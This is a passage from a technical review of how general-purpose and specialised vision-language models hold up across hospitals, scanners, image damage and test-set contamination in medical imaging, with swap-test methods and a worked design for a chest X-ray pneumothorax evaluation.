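Many robustness tests of general-purpose models don't involve a new site. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) took 200 brain MRI images, 200 OCT scans of the retina and 200 chest X-rays, half of them showing disease. They used software to add noise, motion artefacts or uneven brightness, or to crop or rotate the images. They tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three open models.

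Average accuracy on the undamaged images was only 0.60 to 0.65. Weak damage caused a relative drop in accuracy of about 3% for MRI, 9% for OCT and 10% for X-rays, so the loss on X-rays was about six percentage points. When images were too badly damaged for anyone to read reliably, the models pointed out the poor quality only 12% to 19% of the time.

Some kinds of image damage appeared to improve accuracy. Cropping raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MRI from about 0.65 to 0.74, perhaps by removing empty background. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MRI by 8.9%, but this may be because GPT-4o refused fewer questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. Refusals also explain why the prompt could affect results more than the damage did. On X-rays with added motion, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.81 when the prompt allowed only a category and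 0.33 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Anyone comparing two sites should therefore count refusals separately.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models on real eye photographs, which they sorted by quality, from a collection covering 147 Chinese hospitals. Most models were less accurate on the poorer photographs. This test is closer to clinical practice, but the good and poor photographs show different patients, and they do not split the results by hospital or camera.

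OODBench tests models on unusual content by asking whether a photograph contains a certain object, such as a car. Lin and colleagues used two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to flag objects that matched their own names poorly, usually because they were incidental to the scene or had an unusual form. GPT-4o was right on 92% of ordinary questions, 73% of those about objects that one model had flagged and 65% of those about objects that both had flagged. Gemini's results were almost the same (91%, 72% and 64%). The photographs came from existing collections, and the study compared objects rather than cameras. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), which tested 25 models on rare anatomy, also concerns what is in the picture, and a model could fail on rare anatomy whichever scanner produced the image.

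Two studies come closer to testing a change of site. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026) used scans from three research studies to test whether recent models could tell if two brain images of the same person were correctly lined up. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes RadM-Bench, which compares published teaching cases with routine cases from one Chinese hospital.

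| Test | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, added damage | Noise, motion, brightness, cropping or rotation | The patient, the machine and the label |
| Cheng and colleagues, eye photographs | Image quality and the patients | The disease in question |
| Lin and colleagues | The object and how typical it looks | The wording of the questions |
| Callaghan and colleagues | Scanners, settings and patients | The task, the share of misaligned pairs and the way of labelling them |
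| RadM-Bench | The hospital, patients, diseases, language and choice of cases | The models and the scoring |

Only the last two can provide much evidence about new sites, and neither isolates the scanner's effect. Isolating it would require paired capture, such as photographing the same objects with several physical cameras.

### Why a public test set may no longer be external

The training data of a model trained on the web may include a public test set. The model may have learned the images together with their diagnoses, or only what images from that hospital look like. Either way, the test no longer counts as external validation. Even a new, private mammogram from Emory is not external to a model trained on EMBED, because Emory supplied some of its training data.

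When researchers know what data a model was trained on, they can check whether it overlaps with the test data. Nguyen and colleagues used only the Australian half of one public mammography dataset because the other half overlapped with EMBED. They also warn that some encoders had been pretrained on datasets used as external tests. Nobody outside the provider can make the same check for GPT, Gemini or Claude.

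Overlap between test images and training data can create a false drop in accuracy or hide a real one. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% at two hospitals, but the first hospital's images are public and the model has memorized the answers to 20% of them. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76% at the first hospital and 70% at the second, even though the second hospital's images are no harder. Now suppose its true accuracy is 80% on private images from one hospital and 70% on public images from another, and it has memorized the answers to a third of the public ones. It will score 80% at both, hiding the real 10-point drop.

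The RadM-Bench results may contain a false drop of this type. The teaching cases came from Eurorad, a public website, and were up to 25 years old, while the routine cases dated from 2022 to 2024. Two radiologists scored each answer from 0 to 3, partly by how high the model ranked the right diagnosis. Given selected images and a patient history, OpenAI's o3 scored 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine ones. InternVL3-78B, an open model, did better on the routine cases, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.48 on the teaching cases.

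Translating the Chinese histories into English lowered all ten models' scores, nine of them significantly, so language does not explain o3's drop. Prior exposure to Eurorad is one possible explanation. But the teaching cases also included more rare diseases and were chosen because they were instructive, so their histories and images may have pointed more clearly to the diagnosis.

In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on four public mammography datasets. On questions about BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks, GPT-5 was right 69% of the time on CBIS-DDSM, which consists of scanned film, and 37% of the time on INbreast, a Portuguese dataset. GPT-4o had scored 28% and 24%. If older equipment made images harder to read, GPT-5 should have done worse on scanned film. CBIS-DDSM is widely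 used, so GPT-5 may have been trained on it, though easier cases or different answer options could also explain the gap. Florea and colleagues warn about leaked test data.

### Accuracy at new sites

Newer studies of specialised models match the older record. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), the accuracy of a group of networks that classify eye photographs fell from 0.937 on its own data to 0.684 on one outside dataset, and from 0.920 to 0.815 on another. When classifying eyes as glaucoma, myopia or healthy, the group labelled 56% of the healthy eyes in the first outside dataset as glaucoma.

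There is much less evidence about general-purpose models. In 2023, *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on tissue images from several hospitals. Its accuracy was about 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy that low can hardly fall further at a new hospital, so the result can't show whether the model is robust.

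Callaghan and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. They took pairs of aligned MRI images from three sources: A4 (a trial in older people without dementia), ADNI (an Alzheimer's study) and a MICCAI challenge dataset of people with multiple sclerosis. They then copied each pair and shifted or rotated one image in the copy, so half the cases from each source were misaligned and the right answers did not depend on local experts. The scanners and patients changed between sources, but this design rules out changes in prevalence and most changes in labelling.

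The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without an example and then with one aligned and one misaligned example in the prompt. The number of scans in each source determines the number of cases.

| Model | A4 (26 cases) | ADNI (22 cases) | MICCAI (32 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81, then 88 | 95, then 100 | 97, then 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96, then 92 | 91, then 95 | 84, then 97 |
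| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88, then 88 | 100, then 95 | 75, then 91 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73, then 81 | 81, then 86 | 75, then 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73, then 88 | 59, then 86 | 63, then 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62, then 69 | 54, then 64 | 47, then 66 |

GPT-6 Astra made five errors in 26 cases on A4 and one in 32 on MICCAI. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 12. Reliably detecting a real fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would take about 200 cases per site. These results neither confirm nor rule out the kind of loss hospitals have seen with older models.

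The way the researchers drew the images made a clearer difference. In a larger test, they used 52 pairs of MRI and PET scans, showing each pair once aligned and once misaligned. They drew all of these in two styles. One laid the MRI over the PET scan as a half-transparent layer, and the other showed only the outlines of brain structures. Without examples, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 83% of the layered images and 50% of the outlines, which is no better than guessing. GPT-6 Astra scored 88% on the layered images and 74% on the outlines. The patients and machines were the same for both styles, so image preparation alone can greatly reduce a general-purpose model's accuracy. A hospital that prepares its images differently from the original testers could see such a loss even with identical scanners.

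### Ranking and level

If rankings carry over, a hospital could pick the best model from published results even if it could not trust the scores. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with their 15 encoders. They trained a linear probe on each encoder for three tasks: BI-RADS grade, breast density and cancer status. Each task had one source dataset, and the three tasks together had 12 outside datasets. They used rank correlation to compare the encoders' order on the source data with their order on the outside data, where 1 means the orders were the same and 0 means they were unrelated.

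| Task | Source | Rank correlation | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS grade | Vietnam | 0.89 | −0.092 |
| Breast density | United States | 0.76 | −0.092 |
| Cancer status | Australia | 0.61 | +0.017 |

The first two tasks support the prediction, since every encoder's score was likely to fall but the good encoders mostly stayed ahead. For cancer, scores held steady and the ranking changed more, which would count against the prediction. But the cancer labels were less consistent. One dataset's labels came from BI-RADS grades, and some datasets contained far more cancers than a screening clinic would see.

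The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only 15 encoders. A standard approximation gives ranges of about 0.7 to 0.96, 0.4 to 0.92 and 0.1 to 0.86 for the three tasks, so the true correlations may not differ between tasks. The rankings also use each encoder's average over several outside datasets. A buyer needs to know how an encoder will do at a single hospital, and that result is less steady than the average.

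A model's high score on its source data is a weaker guide to how much performance it will lose on new data. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, studied a change of patients rather than machines by training eight models on adult chest X-rays and testing them on children's. The AUROC fell from as much as 0.92 to around 0.78, and the models that did best on adults did not necessarily lose least.

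General-purpose models' rankings on one dataset seem to predict roughly which models will do well on another, but not which will do best. In the alignment test without examples, the rank correlations between the three datasets, calculated from the table above, are 0.75 to 0.81. Claude Sonnet 5 came last on all three, but a different model came first on each: Gemini 3.1 Pro on A4, Gemini 3.8 Flash on ADNI and GPT-6 Astra on MICCAI. Florea and colleagues found a similar reversal when they asked models whether a mammogram showed cancer. GPT-5 beat the smaller GPT-5 Mini on EMBED (53% to 47%) but lost to it on CMMD, a Chinese dataset (55% to 63%).

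In RadM-Bench, o3 led InternVL3-78B by 0.66 points on teaching cases but by only 0.04 on routine ones. A hospital that chose o3 for its large lead on teaching cases would have gained almost nothing on routine ones.

### Broad training and matching training

Nguyen and colleagues grouped their encoders by training. The table gives the average AUROC on outside datasets.

| Training of the encoder | BI-RADS grade | Density | Cancer |
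|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, no text | 0.625 | 0.844 | 0.648 |
| General radiology images, no text | 0.599 | 0.843 | 0.581 |
| Adapted to mammograms, no text | 0.574 | 0.825 | 0.588 |
| General medical images with text | 0.608 | 0.844 | 0.626 |
| Mammograms with text | 0.636 | 0.855 | 0.670 |

Among encoders trained without text, those trained on everyday images did best on all three tasks. The cleanest comparison is between DINOv3, a general encoder, and a copy trained further on mammograms from EMBED. The extra training raised the AUROC slightly for density (0.848 to 0.853) but lowered it for BI-RADS (0.635 to 0.601) and cancer (0.677 to 0.626).

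The best group, however, had learned from mammograms paired with text, so training on images from the same field can help when it also links them to their clinical meaning. Part of this group's lead may come from data overlap. MaMA, the best encoder for density and cancer, had learned from EMBED images paired with text generated from the dataset's own records, including density and BI-RADS entries. EMBED was also the training set for the density task and an external test set for the other two tasks.

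Germani and colleagues found that MammoCLIP, an encoder trained on mammograms, diagnosed better than the general encoder DINOv2 only when the probes were tested on the dataset they were trained on (F1 of 0.73 against 0.62). On other datasets, both scored 0.32.

The evidence for broad training is stronger in eye photographs. In *FOCUS* (2026), general encoders had a higher average AUROC than encoders made for eye images. The largest gap, 0.162, was on the only dataset of mobile phone photographs. That dataset also came from a different population, so the phone may not explain the whole gap. In brain MRI, the encoders that worked best on new datasets were also trained broadly, on scans of many organs.

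A general-purpose model may still be less accurate than a specialised one. GPT-5 answered 53% of the cancer questions on EMBED correctly, while the specialised Mammo-CLIP had a reported accuracy of 82%, although the two tests used different procedures. In the alignment study, two small models trained on outline images scored more than 98% on that task, and the best general-purpose model scored 88%. But the small models did poorly on the layered images, where one of them called every pair aligned, while GPT-6 Astra scored 97% when it had examples. Broad training seems to reduce the loss of accuracy when conditions change, but broadly trained models are often less accurate to begin with.

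### Subtle and global findings

At a new site, the AUROC fell by 0.092 for both breast density and BI-RADS grade. The drop was predicted to be larger for the grade, which can depend on a few specks of calcium, than for density, which is a global property of a mammogram.

The answer changes if the loss is measured against guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.50. The published averages imply that the typical encoder's AUROC for BI-RADS fell from about 0.70 at the source to 0.61 outside it, so it lost nearly half of its margin over guessing. For density, the AUROC fell from about 0.93 to 0.84, which is about a fifth of that margin. Testers should choose whether to use the absolute or the relative loss before they see the results. Radiologists in different countries may also apply BI-RADS grades differently, so labelling could account for some of the difference.

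*From Canon to Nikon* (2026), which used an encoder trained on eye images, also found that performance changed little between retinal cameras for some diseases but fell substantially for others. Higher resolution did not consistently close the gaps. Among the Nikon photographs, 18.6% were inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones, so the cause may have been poor photography rather than the camera itself.

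Two results show that fine detail is difficult for general-purpose models, but the prediction that a new scanner would make it more difficult is still untested. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 multimodal models, including GPT and Gemini models, on public brain scans. The models were nearly perfect at naming the type of scan and the viewing angle but much worse at naming the exact diagnosis. In the alignment test with outlines and no examples, GPT-6 Astra reliably detected only large shifts. Testing the prediction would require comparing the loss on coarse and fine tasks across scanners, which neither test did.

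### Shared weak spots

OODBench's selection method also tests whether one model's weaknesses reveal another's. Objects that CLIP or BLIP-2 matched poorly were also hard for GPT-4o and Gemini, and those that both matched poorly were the hardest. Using other image-text models to choose the objects changed the four tested models' accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Cheap public models can therefore help find difficult photographs for testing an expensive closed one. This works at least partly because small or half-hidden objects are hard for anyone to recognize, so the overlap in difficulty is weak evidence that the models share a flaw in how they process a particular camera's images.

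The agreement is less consistent for sites and artefacts. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) compared two medical models at three institutions. Both missed nearly every labelled finding at one institution. But one model had a higher false-alarm rate for all six findings at another institution, while the other model's rates differed mainly for two. In the alignment test without examples, A4 was the hardest dataset for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, ADNI for GPT-5.6 Luna, and MICCAI for the other three models.

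With examples in the prompt, A4 became the hardest dataset for four of the six models and ADNI for the other two. The examples, which came from a MICCAI subject, raised average accuracy across the six models by about 17 percentage points on MICCAI, 8 on ADNI and 6 on A4. MICCAI had the most room to improve because its scores started lowest, but the examples may also have helped most with images that resembled them. If so, a hospital that copies a published prompt with its examples could introduce a weakness that the model doesn't otherwise have. Callaghan and colleagues note that two Gemini models each got worse on one dataset with the examples, though each drop was only one extra error, going by the case counts.

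Two versions of the same model can also differ. Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Anthropic upgraded it during their experiments. On brain scans ruined by motion, the older version pointed out the poor quality 83% of the time and the upgraded one 63%.

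## Checking that the model uses the image

A model that ignores the image looks stable when the scanner changes. Suppose a hospital X-rays each of 200 patients on two machines and asks a model whether each image shows pneumonia. A model that always answers "yes" gives the same answer to both images of every patient. The test would find no effect of the machine, although the model has detected nothing. Testers should therefore check that the answers depend on the image before they compare devices.

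Partial reliance on text is harder to notice. Suppose a model gets 70% of cases right from the patient's history alone and 80% when it also has the image. If a new scanner makes the images useless to the model, its accuracy falls by only 10 points, to 70%.

Image use may also help predict which models cope with new conditions. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measured the share of visual details in a model's written reasoning that matched what it had been shown. Across eight models and three tasks, this share correlated at 0.83 with the accuracy that models kept in unfamiliar settings. Stronger models tend to do better on both measures, but the correlation was still 0.78 among five models of similar size. The tasks were video questions and navigation, and the most accurate of the eight models was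 GPT-4o, so the result is only suggestive for current models and medical images.

### Answers given without an image

The simplest check is to leave the image out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When prompts included the extra instructions that evaluators often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

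A failed upload could therefore produce a diagnosis instead of an error message. Attaching an image raises the token count (the number of units into which a model divides its input), so testers can check the count for signs of a failed upload. A higher count confirms that the image arrived, but not that it affected the answer.

Asadi and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard image and video benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. That figure exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images and 50% by guessing without them keeps 62.5% of its accuracy. But guessing does not explain all of the accuracy that remains. On a microscopy benchmark with five answer options, where guessing would give about 20%, GPT-5.1 scored about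 44% without images and 61.5% with them.

Some of this success comes from how people write benchmarks. The same researchers trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average, so a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

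The wording of the prompt affects this check. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A tester who wants to know how much a model can get from the text should leave the image out without mentioning it.

Refusals can also distort the result. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the image and 38% without it, while guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3% without the image because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the safer response, but it makes the drop in accuracy when the image is removed a poor measure of how much a model uses images when it has them.

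### The swap test

A more informative check is to give the model another patient's image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), using eight systems with public weights and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five of the systems took images and text, two were language models that received only the question, and one was an image-only classifier used as a reference.

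The questions came from three sources:

- 452 asked about a finding that was always present, in a region that a radiologist had marked.
- 1,400 asked about findings that were present in 650 cases and absent in 750.
- 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray.

For the first two groups, the researchers asked the same question with two replacement X-rays, one with the same label for the finding and one with the opposite label. They then calculated three measures from the questions the system had originally answered correctly.

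- **Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR):** the percentage of correct answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- **Opposite-label flip rate (OFR):** the percentage of correct answers that change after an opposite-label swap.
- **Swap specificity premium (SSP):** OFR − (100 − UAR).

Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, originally answered 1,150 of these questions correctly. After the opposite-label swap, 48.4% of the answers changed, as they should have. After the same-label swap, 74.3% stayed the same, so 25.7% changed although the correct answer had not. The SSP is therefore 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7.

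Each question has one replacement image with the finding and one without it, so the SSP equals sensitivity plus specificity on those images, minus 100. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect model scores 100. Qwen's SSP of 22.7 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 61%.

| System | Input | Accuracy (%) | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and text | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
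| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and text | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and text | 47.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and text | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Text only | 55.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Text only | 40.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | Image only | 72.2 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

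The classifier's accuracy covers only the first two groups of questions. Gemma's SSP differs slightly from the formula because it includes only questions answered after both swaps.

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question, so it would pass any test of stability across scanners. Mistral's answers changed in 15.0% of cases when the image swap changed the label and in 13.6% when the label stayed the same. Without the same-label swap, the 15.0% might be mistaken for weak image use.

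Accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, scored 55.3% on the pooled questions, outscoring two of the systems that received them. It scored 91.8% on the questions where every finding was present, because it nearly always answered "yes". On the 1,400 mixed questions it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% that always answering "no" would have scored. On the questions that need the image, Gemma had the best balanced accuracy of the multimodal systems, but it beat the text-only model by only 10.4 percentage points.

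Systems kept the same classification on X-rays from a second hospital, but their use of the image varied by finding. For pneumonia and consolidation, the four systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%, a difference that an average over all findings would hide.

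How much a model uses the image may also depend on how the hospital takes the X-ray. Gemma's OFR was 58.3 on images taken from back to front and 50.9 on images taken from front to back, which are mostly portable X-rays of sicker patients. The two groups also differed in their mix of findings, so the view may not be the cause of the gap.

A positive SSP does not rule out shortcuts. The replacement image comes from a different person, who may also have other diseases or medical devices. A model that detects chest drains instead of pneumothorax could therefore pass the swap test.

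### Hiding or erasing the finding

Lotfinia and colleagues placed a black rectangle over the region marked by the radiologist to test whether answers depended on the right part of the image. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three multimodal systems that used the image. A rectangle of the same size changed 3% to 10% when placed in a far corner, and 10% to 15% when placed mostly at the mirror-image position. Covering the marked region therefore changed more answers than covering other areas, but most correct answers stayed the same.

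A model can use the image and still have a low rate on this test. Covering the region changed only 6.3% of the image-only classifier's correct answers, even though that classifier relies entirely on the image. Two radiologists who read a subset of the same covered images changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers. Answers can stay the same because signs outside the rectangle can reveal a disease, and the marked regions were often incomplete. The swap test is a better way to tell whether a model uses images at all.

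*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine newer closed models by erasing lesions instead of covering them. Software replaced each lesion with plausible tissue in 219 images, including X-rays, brain scans and colonoscopy photographs. As a control, it filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The models still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions.

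| Model | Correct on images with the lesion intact | Reported an erased lesion | Reported a lesion in a healthy image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 41% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 52% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 59% | 28% |

These models use the image to some extent. If they had answered from the question alone, they would have reported lesions about as often in healthy images as in the others. The higher rate for images with erased lesions probably also reflects signs of disease that the software left behind. Two trainee physicians who did not know which images were edited reported a finding in 55% of their readings of these images.

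The physicians' readings supported the erasure only in colonoscopy, and that check covered just six erased images. The nine models together reported a polyp in 45% of the 83 colonoscopy images from which the software had erased one. This is the strongest sign that current models sometimes report what the question mentions instead of what the image shows.

Gurram also trained a small model on edited images of this kind. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as still present, but in X-rays from another source it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax. A model can be good at detecting that a lesion has been removed and still miss a disease that was rare in its training data.

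Evidence from swapped images is more limited for closed models. Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 multiple-choice questions with images that matched a different answer option. GPT-5 answered 83% of the original questions correctly and 52% of the altered ones. The researchers took the drop as evidence that the model uses images poorly, but the new images may also have been harder to interpret, and 52% is far above the score expected from guessing.

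Neither a model's explanation nor its confidence can replace these tests. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model gave the same answer and the same detailed visual reasoning for the correct X-ray and for a shuffled one. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, Qwen was more confident on average in correct answers that stayed the same when the marked region was covered (94%) than in those that changed (82%).

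### How to run the check

The swap test needs only the model's answers, so it works through an API. The steps below adapt the published audits for a hospital testing a closed model.

1. Choose the findings that matter for the intended use. For each one, collect equal numbers of images with and without it, and ask about all of them in the same words.
2. For each image, choose a same-label and an opposite-label replacement from other patients. Match them on device, view, sex and age group, so that the swap doesn't also change the scanner or contradict the patient's history. An opposite-label image that closely resembles the original makes a harder test, and *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses software to find such images.
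3. Run the original images twice, then both sets of replacements. The repeat run shows how often answers change by chance, since some closed models cannot be set to give the same output every time.
4. Run the questions without images and without mentioning that they are missing. Count refusals separately.
5. Calculate the SSP and its margin of error, first overall and then for each finding.
6. Compare the model's balanced accuracy with its score on the run without images and with the 50% that a constant answer would get.

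If n is the number of originally correct answers, p is the share that change after the opposite-label swap and q is the share that change after the same-label swap, the margin of error on the SSP is roughly

±1.96 × √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n).

With Qwen's rates, the margin of error is about ±13 points for 100 correct answers and ±9 for 200. A model that is right 65% of the time would need about 310 questions to reach 200 correct answers, so the five runs would take 1,550 calls. Fifty correct answers on one finding give a margin of ±18, which is precise enough to show that a model ignores the image but not to compare findings. Comparing devices takes more cases.

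| Result | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No answers change after either swap | The model ignores the image | Stop; a test of scanners would be meaningless |
| Answers change equally often after both swaps | The answers vary, but not with the finding | Compare with the repeat run, then stop unless another prompt helps |
| Answers change much more often after the opposite-label swap | The answers depend on something in the image that goes with the label | Check for shortcuts, then test devices |
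| The SSP is high for some findings and near zero for others | The model uses the image only for some findings | Test devices only for the findings that pass |
| The model refuses without an image | It handles missing images safely | Rely on the swaps to judge image use |

Lotfinia and colleagues counted a system as using the image if the margin of error on its SSP excluded zero. This test is lenient, since Qwen passed it with a balanced accuracy of about 61% on the replacement images. A hospital should set its own minimum based on how much it expects the image to contribute.

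### When the text is part of the case

Pathologists and radiologists consider the clinical context when they write reports, as *Intelligent histology for tumor neurosurgery* points out, and a model can reasonably do the same. Text can also be very informative. In *What are you looking at?*, a model that combined chest X-rays with clinical reports had an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.941 for text alone and 0.629 and 0.677 for the two image-only models. If those reports described the X-rays, however, the text already contained much of the answer.

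This is a good reason not to demand that a model rely on the image alone, but the check is still needed because the text can change between hospitals too. Buckley and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* (2026) that models' accuracy on clinical image challenges rises with the amount of informative text. A model that depends on detailed histories may therefore do worse where doctors write short ones. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* lists reporting conventions among the differences between institutions. There is little direct evidence of how much such differences affect current models, but scores in RadM-Bench were lower after translation, which suggests that wording can matter.

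Suppose doctors at one hospital write "suspected pneumonia" only when they have good reason to, and 60% of those patients have it. At a second hospital, a template adds the phrase to every request, and 10% of the patients have pneumonia. A model that answers "yes" whenever it finds the phrase is right 60% of the time at the first hospital and 10% at the second, even if their scanners are identical. Paired capture would not reveal this failure, because both images of a patient come with the same text.

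A hospital that wants a second opinion on an X-ray gains little from a model that repeats the referring doctor's suspicion. Testers can measure how much the image adds by running each case with the text alone, the image alone and both together. On one set of published cases, Gu and colleagues found that adding the image raised GPT-5's accuracy from 68% to 81%. On another set, accuracy rose only from 83% to 87%, so a model could stop using the image there and still appear to do well.

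Testers can also keep the image and replace the history with a neutral one, or with one that suggests a different diagnosis. If many answers follow the new history even though the image clearly shows the finding, tests at a new site should include that site's request forms as well as its images.

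## Building a test that varies the capture

Suppose a group of three hospitals wants a general-purpose model to flag collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays, so that radiologists can read those images first. The hospitals own machines from two makers, A and B. The group needs to know whether the model misses more collapsed lungs on one maker's machines, and whether the way staff prepare the images causes more misses.

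Published results can't settle this. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the model, which has since been superseded, on 380 X-rays of children from one Taiwanese medical centre. Half of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The model flagged 57% to 61% of the collapsed lungs, depending on the prompt, and correctly identified 96% to 98% of the normal images as normal. By one measure of size, it caught about 20% of small collapses and 77% of large ones. The researchers left out poor-quality images, images showing tubes, and every view except the standard back-to-front one. This kept the test clean but excluded most portable X-rays, which are often the only ones the sickest patients have.

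Before comparing machines, the group should use image swaps to check that the model can recognise a collapsed lung at all. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* tested five open models on 432 X-rays with this condition, and two of the models flagged none of them. One of these, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also found none of 100 cases at either 512 or 1,024 pixels, so comparing the two image sizes would have shown no drop in detection.

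### Choosing what to vary

Chest X-rays can differ in the machine, its exposure settings, its processing software and whether the unit is fixed or portable. After capture, they can differ in file conversion, brightness window, resizing and compression. Two options for each of these eight factors would give 256 combinations, and no hospital has enough X-rays of collapsed lungs to test them all. The group can use its own records to find which factors matter most. Suppose one year of X-rays, leaving out patients who already had a chest drain, looks like this:

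| Machine | X-rays | Collapsed lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Maker A, fixed | 20,000 | 200 |
| Maker A, portable | 1,000 | 40 |
| Maker B, fixed | 10,000 | 100 |
| Maker B, portable | 8,000 | 320 |

Most of maker A's cases come from fixed units, and most of maker B's come from portable ones. If the model detected 90% of cases on fixed units and 75% on portable ones, regardless of maker, its sensitivity would be 87.5% for A and 78.6% for B. The group might then replace or exclude maker B's machines for no reason.

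Some evidence suggests that the type of X-ray unit matters. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, covering the marked finding changed 72% of Gemma's correct answers on back-to-front X-rays but only 21% on the mostly portable front-to-back ones, though the two sets of X-rays also differed in the findings they showed.

The group can avoid the false difference between makers by sampling 100 cases of collapsed lung from each of the four rows. Maker A's portable units supply only 40 cases a year, so the test needs two and a half years of archived images. The row with the fewest cases limits how many other factors the group can vary.

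| Factor | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Vary | The group wants to compare makers |
| Fixed or portable unit | Vary | The mix differs between makers |
| Processing software | Record | There are too few cases to fill every version |
| Exposure settings | Record | Staff adjust them to the patient's size |
| File conversion and brightness window | Compare on the same files, then fix | The group controls them |
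| Resizing and compression | Compare on the same files, then fix | The group controls them up to the point of upload |

Factors in the "record" rows can still explain a failure later. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* reports results by software version but leaves out versions with fewer than 50 test patients. A hospital can set a similar minimum, as long as it lists the omitted versions as untested.

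### Converting the files

A converter must process the numbers in a DICOM file to get the brightness values that a screen should show. *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a system for analysing radiology images, names three required steps: rescaling the stored values, applying the display window, and inverting images stored with black and white reversed. If only maker B's files use the reversed scale, a converter that skips the last step will send negatives of B's images to the model. The group could then mistake a software error for a fault in the machines.

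Even a correct converter involves choices. For one set of chest X-rays, *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) made the darkest valid pixel in each image black and the brightest one white. This is easy to reproduce, but a single bright object can reduce the contrast everywhere else. Suppose the lungs have values from 1,000 to 2,000, the darkest pixel is 0 and a metal marker reaches 4,000. The lungs then get about 64 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. A window from 1,000 to 2,000 would give the lungs all 256 levels, which could help show a faint line such as the edge of a collapsed lung.

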